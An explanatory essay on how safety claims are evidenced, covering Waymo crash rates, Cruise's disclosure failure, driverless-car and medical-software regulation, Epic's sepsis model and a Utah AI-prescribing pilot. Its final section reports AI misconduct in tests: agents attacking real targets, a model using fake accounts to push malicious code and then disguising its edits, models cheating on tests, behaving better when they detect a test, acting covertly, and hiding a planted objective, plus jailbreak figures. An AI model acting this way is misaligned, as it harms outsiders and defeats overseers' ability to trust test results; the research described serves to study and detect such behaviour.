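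The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, which gave a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while Austin showed a 4% increase on a small sample.

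The agreement on injuries is reassuring, but both studies rely on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo but not for its competitors.

Waymo does not yet claim a reduction in deaths. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing a lower rate with 95% confidence. There has also been a death in a crash involving a Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death counts in this comparison because the national rate also includes deaths in crashes where one of the cars was stationary. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi because it covers motorways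 and country roads.

Deaths have probably fallen along with serious injuries, but the injury data does not prove it, because a driverless car could have fewer crashes overall and still have a rare fault that kills. Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" would include such deaths, but with so few crashes, one or two deaths would be hard to detect in the category's overall rate.

### What a software update does to the evidence

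All these figures combine years of driving by different versions of the software and hardware. Updates are meant to change how the car drives, and miles driven by earlier versions are evidence about a new version only to the extent that it drives like them.

Suppose a new release is as dangerous as the average human driver and covers 5 million miles before anyone withdraws it. It would have about 19 injury crashes instead of three, but the pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Waymo would surely notice the extra crashes if it looked at the release by itself. The same check does not work for deaths. After 10 million miles without a death, the formula shows only that the new release's death rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, and that upper limit is 27 times the national rate.

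As with aircraft, what engineers already know about the design also counts as evidence of safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem argues that the realistic question is how much confidence test driving adds to what people already had.

For example, suppose a release is either good, with a tenth of the human death rate, or bad, with twice the human rate. If it drives 50 million miles without a death, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of 2.8. An engineer who was 90% sure beforehand that it was good should now be 96% sure, while one who was 50% sure should be only 74% sure.

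Near misses can supply evidence sooner than deaths do. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a European Commission paper from October 2026 on such early indicators. The researchers used recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is not yet known how well the same measure would predict crashes by driverless cars, which may fail in situations that people find easy.

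### Simulated crashes and the safety case

Developers can also create dangerous situations deliberately. A pedestrian may step out from behind a van at the wrong moment only once in millions of miles, but a simulator can repeat the event thousands of times with small changes of speed and angle. On a closed track, staff can stage the same event with a dummy and check whether the simulation was accurate.

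Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because a car can avoid causing many crashes just by obeying speed limits and stopping at red lights, whereas avoiding a crash that someone else starts takes skill.

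Waymo also compares its software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired human driver with "eyes on the conflict". This partly makes up for the lack of mileage data on attentive drivers, but someone has to validate the models of both the human driver and the other cars.

Waymo combines this evidence in a safety case for its driverless service, whose top claim is that the system has an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo divides the possible hazards into groups, sets acceptance criteria for them, and measures every candidate release against the criteria. The tests cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates it. The safety case also has to justify the criteria, including why meeting them is enough. Crash data from the road are a later check on whether the process approved the right releases.

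UL 4600, a voluntary American standard from 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard consists largely of lists of hazards, faults and bad arguments, which the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out. It sets no maximum crash rate and includes no driving test. Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case once the cars are on the road. An independent assessor must review the case, but may work for the same company if sufficiently separate from the engineers.

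Such lists make it harder to overlook a hazard, but they cannot show that the safety case is complete. Two companies could also both follow UL 4600 while accepting quite different levels of risk.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the impact for a side collision, after which the car was designed to pull over. It did so with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

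Pulling over was a safety feature, because a car stopped in the middle of a road is a hazard and moving it to the kerb is usually right. But like the robot's winch, this backup depended on an assumption, here that the software could locate the person the car had hit. A test with a dummy under the car would have revealed the fault, but nobody had thought to run one.

Cruise met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had licensed the cars, later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection had interfered in some meetings. Nobody had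 described the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports, and in a settlement with federal prosecutors it admitted to submitting a false one. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

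Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them. The distinction makes little difference to anyone relying on the evidence. Cruise held the best record of the crash, from the car's cameras and logs, and the officials could not have known from the video they saw that anything was missing. A safety case has the same weakness whenever the company that writes it also chooses which test results to include.

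### Who checks the case

Governments have begun to require safety cases by law. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Gardner (2026) reports in *UN Automated Driving Regulation* that a car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that its manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case that combines simulation, track tests and real-world driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) adds that manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. Each car must record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting after approval.

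Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules contain no single performance number. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group similarly explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark. How well the rules work therefore depends a good deal on who reviews the safety case.

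The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under the older one, from 1958, they form UN Regulation No. 185. A manufacturer submits its safety case to the approval authority of one member country, and other members that apply the regulation accept its decision. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 members, so 13 would have to object. Those that voted in June were unanimous.

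Mutual recognition spares makers from proving the same thing dozens of times, but a car then need only satisfy the least demanding authority. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for an authority's competence also applied to countries that receive approved cars, and Britain's delegate explained that they bind only the authority that grants the approval.

The regulation also has gaps. In September 2026 Britain submitted a list of mismatches between the regulation's requirements and its assessment provisions, including requirements with no instructions for checking them. Japan has asked for work on "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from seeing the road to choosing a manoeuvre. Assessors cannot easily inspect such a model's decisions or work out why a car using it crashed. The Netherlands has suggested auditing how companies manage AI, including how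 they collect data and control changes, so that a model update would not need a new approval. This would be practical for companies that update often, but the authority would be trusting the company's process without checking each new version.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and a named company becomes responsible for how it drives. The standard is again a careful and competent human driver. The Act also makes it a crime for such a company to withhold safety information or supply false information, the kind of conduct at issue in the Cruise case. Most of this is not yet in operation. In July 2026 Gardner still expected detailed secondary legislation on approval, licensing and monitoring, and the government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

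The United States is not a party to the 1958 treaty. It voted for the same requirements under a 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition and lets each country decide whether to adopt them into law. NHTSA (2026) had asked the public in January how the draft might relate to future American rules, but so far it has not made the requirements binding. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover things like brakes and airbags, not how well a computer drives. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes continued efforts in the first half of the year to relax the rules for manufacturers, including a request for comments on standards that may no longer serve a safety purpose.

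No federal official has to read a safety case before a driverless car goes into service, though some states, including California, require permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and can investigate defects and force recalls. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, says current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, including a proposed chapter on safety cases, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

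## A hospital sepsis alarm tested by outsiders

Waymo's crash figures come from the cities where people ride in its cars, but a hospital that buys prediction software usually has only figures that the seller calculated for other hospitals. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and a high score alerts the staff.

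Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic put the model's AUC, a common measure of accuracy, at 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although it was proprietary and outsiders knew little about how it worked.

Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan did an external validation of a proprietary sepsis prediction model, which means they tested it on patients from outside the data used to build it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) covers 38,455 adult stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and reports an AUC of 0.63.

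### Hits, misses and false alarms

The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their published totals give this table:

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be sepsis, here 843 of 6,971, or 12%. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had about seven false alarms for each correct one. Many of the correct alerts would have given them no new information, because only 183 were for patients whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

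AUC does not depend on where a hospital sets the alert threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis had a higher peak score than a randomly chosen stay without it, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan data contain about 92 million such pairs of stays, and the model ranked about 63% of them correctly.

Positive predictive value depends on the threshold. In a pathologists' magazine in 2019, Aquino reported Epic's own figures as 16% at a low threshold and 50% at a high one. The value also depends on how common sepsis is. Suppose the model kept its sensitivity of 33% and its false-alarm rate of 17% at a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis. Among 10,000 patients, it would catch 66 of the 200 cases and raise 1,666 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alerts would be right.

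### Why Epic's figure did not carry over

Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment based on what doctors recognised and wrote down. The Michigan team also used clinical signs, such as failing organs. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered billing codes alone too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Another hospital that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes got an AUC of 0.83 on 11,512 stays, at the top of Epic's range.

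The timing of the scores mattered at least as much. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics. Counting such a score as a correct prediction would credit the model with detecting what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan researchers counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from the first three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80.

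Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found the same difficulty in two county emergency departments in Texas. The alert appeared at some point in 41% of visits with sepsis. Within a six-hour window around sepsis, its sensitivity was 14.7% and its median warning time was zero minutes.

The first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions at once, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so the worst result was slightly below chance.

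"The model has an AUC of at least 0.76" is therefore an incomplete specification. A checkable version would specify the patients, the definition of sepsis and the latest time at which a score still counts. Changing any of these makes a different claim, which may be false even if the original was true. In the terms used for formal proofs, the software S stayed the same while the environment E and the property Φ both changed.

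### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. Epic's tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

This time the developer's figure held up fairly well. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems after each had switched to the new version. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test:

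| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Epic advises against relying on the score before a blood count is available, so the bottom row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity drops from 60% to 42%.

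The alarm has improved since 2021, but by less than the jump from 0.63 to 0.92 suggests. Wong and colleagues kept the old version running silently on the same patients, and the new version beat it at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at some sites it also looked better than it had in 2021. This is probably in part because the new study included people who visited an emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis.

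Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how large this effect can be. They tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. Sixty-eight per cent of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUC was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, the group doctors most need help with.

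The same study applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients. The definition designed for research gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89, the one for public-health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85, and the one based on a federal quality measure gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94. Under the research definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the study counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected.

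Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from staff, which avoids a problem in the four-site study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. A live alarm can therefore make its own predictions more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and staff already had alerts from the old version.

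Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients, but a small hospital may not have enough data. A hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases to measure a sensitivity of around 60% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 2.2%, it would need about 17,000 encounters to find that many cases. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Neither 2026 study measured whether the new version saves lives.

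### Which medical software the FDA reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, and some software counts as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that a 2016 law exempts software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from medical tests and sensors.
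- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that looks for tumours in scans fails the first condition, and the FDA reviews it. Software that advises patients directly fails the third, and CITI Program, a training provider, says the FDA generally treats it as a device. A sepsis alarm is harder to classify. It may read only patient records, but a nurse who has to act within minutes can hardly work through the reasons for a score. In 2022 the FDA gave sepsis alarm software as an example of a device. By then, Epic's model was running in hundreds of hospitals. In 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis.

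The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of the exemption. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January (Chen, 2026, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software*). The main relaxation is for software that gives a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions (ArentFox Schiff, *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*).

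Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that most existing policies remain and that the revision is not a fundamental deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, see a broader reading of the exemption and point out that the FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment. On 7 January, the agency also withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

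A developer whose product is exempt does not have to show the FDA any performance figures, so the hospital is the first outsider to check the product. FDA review would only partly have solved the problem with Epic's claim, because the agency mostly examines evidence the developer has gathered from patients at a limited number of sites. A hospital with different patients would still have to run its own test.

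### Approving updates in advance

A developer that significantly changes a device normally has to submit a new application to the FDA. This rule suits a pacemaker better than a model that its developer retrains every few months. Since 2022, the law has let developers include a predetermined change control plan in an application. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

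The plan has three parts: a list of the intended changes, a protocol that fixes the data, tests and pass marks for each change, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. For a sepsis alarm, the plan might allow yearly retraining on data from recent patients. The protocol could require at least 60% sensitivity and 20% positive predictive value on 50,000 new encounters, with separate results for each type of hospital. A version that failed would not be used on patients. A change that gave the device a new purpose, such as predicting heart attacks, would need a new application.

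The plan requires new evidence for each version of the software, judged against a standard the developer cannot adjust afterwards. This addresses a problem that updates also cause for driverless cars, where miles driven by an old version are weak evidence about a new one. The protocol also has to limit the number of attempts. If a test wrongly passes a useless update 5% of the time, a developer that tries 20 useless updates, each on fresh data, has a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

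Local training complicates this, because hospitals that train Epic's second version on their own patients end up with different models under the same name. A change control plan can cover such local adaptations, but the FDA would then be approving a procedure for producing models, and someone at each hospital would have to run the tests.

### Utah's first hundred acne patients

Regulators can also let an AI system start work under close supervision and relax the checks as evidence comes in. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. It serves adults with mild to moderate acne, and chooses from preapproved topical treatments on the basis of photographs and answers to medical questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

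1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 500 or so, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily, after the fact.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the error rate is below about 3%. Another 500 without an error would lower that limit to about 0.5%. A dangerous mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients and a 55% chance of not appearing among all 600.

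Complete agreement in the first stage would also be slightly suspicious. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If the true rate is 96%, the chance that physicians agree with all of the first 100 recommendations is under 2%. Complete agreement might mean that the pilot's patients are easier to treat, or that the physicians have begun to approve whatever the screen shows. One safeguard against the second problem would be to have physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. With four disagreements in the 100 cases, the upper limit on the disagreement rate rises to about 9%.

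Disagreements are not always errors, since two doctors may reasonably prescribe different creams. In an earlier pilot in Utah, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Slides from the State of Utah on that pilot use a sensible baseline, which is how often reviewers agree with one another. Reviewers agreed with the AI about as often.

The last stage can detect a common fault but will miss most isolated ones. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that in the Doctronic pilot, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which about 10% are sampled. A single dangerous prescription then has about a 90% chance of going unreviewed. The AI would have to make about 22 such mistakes for reviewers to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

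The physicians who review Nolla's prescriptions are not outsiders. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical advisor, belongs to the team that oversees the pilot. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Fadul says Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is far more than 100 patients, but it is the developer's own evidence, as were Epic's 405,000 encounters. The company sends the state monthly reports with patient numbers and any outcomes it has observed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (2026) lets Nolla give data to outside auditors the office has vetted, and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

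In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to one such arrangement, the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers that letter. The state's slides list several changes to the pilot, including outside validation of the reported data and the removal of one drug.

Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the system in the Nolla pilot is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had to review it first. The system analyses photographs and deals directly with patients, so it appears to fail at least two of the four conditions for exemption. Dinsmore reports that when the Doctronic pilot raised similar questions, the FDA declined to comment and called the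 matter outside its purview.

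## Stress tests of frontier language models

A sepsis alarm has one job, and hospital records eventually show which of its alerts were right. A frontier language model will attempt almost any task, including some that its developer hopes it cannot do or will refuse. Nobody can list all those tasks, let alone draw a fair sample of them. Developers and government institutes therefore rely heavily on stress tests, which put a model in hostile, unusual or tempting conditions in order to make it fail. They look for three things:

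- dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon
- resistance to misuse, meaning how well the model's safeguards hold up against people who try to get round them
- conduct, meaning what the model does of its own accord when its task conflicts with a rule or with other people's interests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests for all three.

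### A network with no planted way in

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

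AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
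| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

One successful run is enough to show that a model can break into this network, and anyone with the log can see how. Success in all twelve runs is also unlikely to be luck. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all twelve less than 5% of the time. The logs matter because models sometimes cheat. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so completing a task does not by itself prove that a model has the skill being tested.

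The result still depends on the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours.

Failed attempts support much weaker conclusions than successful ones. A model that fails all 12 of its attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 22%, and at that rate an attacker who tried ten times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers may also have given the model too little computing power. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how difficult a task models can solve.

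Results also depend on the choice of target. In September the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The same model then got through Zero Energy in every completed run. These results can both be right because the targets differ, but the score of zero on the Elite challenges was a poor guide to what the model could do elsewhere.

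OpenAI's safety policy allows for this difficulty. Its "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, so it strengthened its safeguards. AISI later said that the Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

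### Attacks on the safeguards

Once a model can attack networks, the safety of the public version depends largely on the safeguards that AISI had switched off. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one through.

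Attackers also deliberately look for prompts that work. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. Attackers who learned of one such jailbreak would use it, which could quickly make a 91.5% refusal rate irrelevant.

### Unsanctioned attacks during a test

AISI found its most striking result about model behaviour by accident. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models search them for a protected piece of data, in a total of 122 runs. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic.

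AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions found in the logs. AI agents took these actions in 10 of the runs, against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

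The logs show that a model can try to deceive strangers to complete a task without being asked to. They are less useful for estimating how often this would happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents with correct instructions misbehaved too.

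AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers took the model's summary of its progress from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it directly about the attack.

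After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued with the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even after all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples when the researchers added a section that explicitly ruled out the attack. Five other models frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. An evaluator who only interviewed these models would have had little reason to expect the attacks.

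The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. But its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may partly explain its better conduct. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of newer models' better behaviour comes from improved training and how much from recognising tests. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because the model recognised simulations too often for the researchers to trust the results.

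Results on model conduct also vary between tests. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had found in its own tests that Astra was far less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions.

### What a clean result is worth

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test leaves the same test record as one that always behaves well. The value of a clean record as evidence of safety therefore depends on how often a flawed model would also produce one.

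Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, such as a willingness to attack outsiders, so the prior probability that any one of them is flawed is 10%. Suppose also that models without the flaw always pass the test.

- If flawed models pass 90% of the time, 90 of them pass along with the 900 sound ones. The chance that a model that passed is flawed is 90/990, or 9.1%.
- If flawed models pass only 5% of the time, five of them pass. The chance is then 5/905, or 0.6%.

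In general, if p is the prior probability of a flaw and f is the share of flawed models that pass:

*P(flaw, given a pass) = pf / (pf + 1 − p)*

The developer could publish the same clean report in both cases, even though the remaining risk is about 16 times higher in the first. But a single failure would prove that the model is flawed, because in this example sound models never fail.

Repeating the test helps only if the results are independent. If every flawed model has a 90% chance of passing each time, ten clean results lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 3.7%. But suppose that 90% of flawed models recognise every test and always pass, and the other 10% never recognise a test and always fail. The first clean result then lowers the probability from 10% to 9.1%, and later clean results don't change it, because the only flawed models left are those that recognise tests.

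Test awareness also makes failures harder to interpret, because a model that attacks a target it believes is simulated might not attack a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such failures as important evidence, because models can be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

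Anthropic searched about 481 million logs for similar cases and found none of comparable severity beyond these four. This is another claim that something is absent, so its strength depends on what share of incidents the search would miss. The search found all four known incidents, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### Training a model not to scheme

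Researchers can try to change a model's test awareness to find out how much it matters. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The study concerned "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. They then ran the models on 26 tests, comprising more than 180 scenarios, that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

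The models' written reasoning often included remarks that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

Suppose o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test. If it recognised half of the scenarios, its measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 0.8% in the others, still far below the 13% before training. Recognition could explain the whole reduction only if o3 recognised about 97% of the scenarios. That seems high for a model from 2025, so the training probably had a real effect. But if a newer model recognised 99% of the scenarios, the same measured rate would be compatible with covert action in 40% of the situations it took to be real.

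### The search for a planted objective

The Bayesian calculation needs a value for f, the share of flawed models that pass. Researchers can estimate f by building a flaw into a model and asking others to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes such a test.

Language models are often trained to give answers that score highly with a second model, called a reward model. Anthropic's researchers trained a language model on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these errors, and it also exploited others that were only described in the documents. It had acquired the objective of getting high scores from the reward model, even at the user's expense, and further training taught it not to reveal this.

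Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

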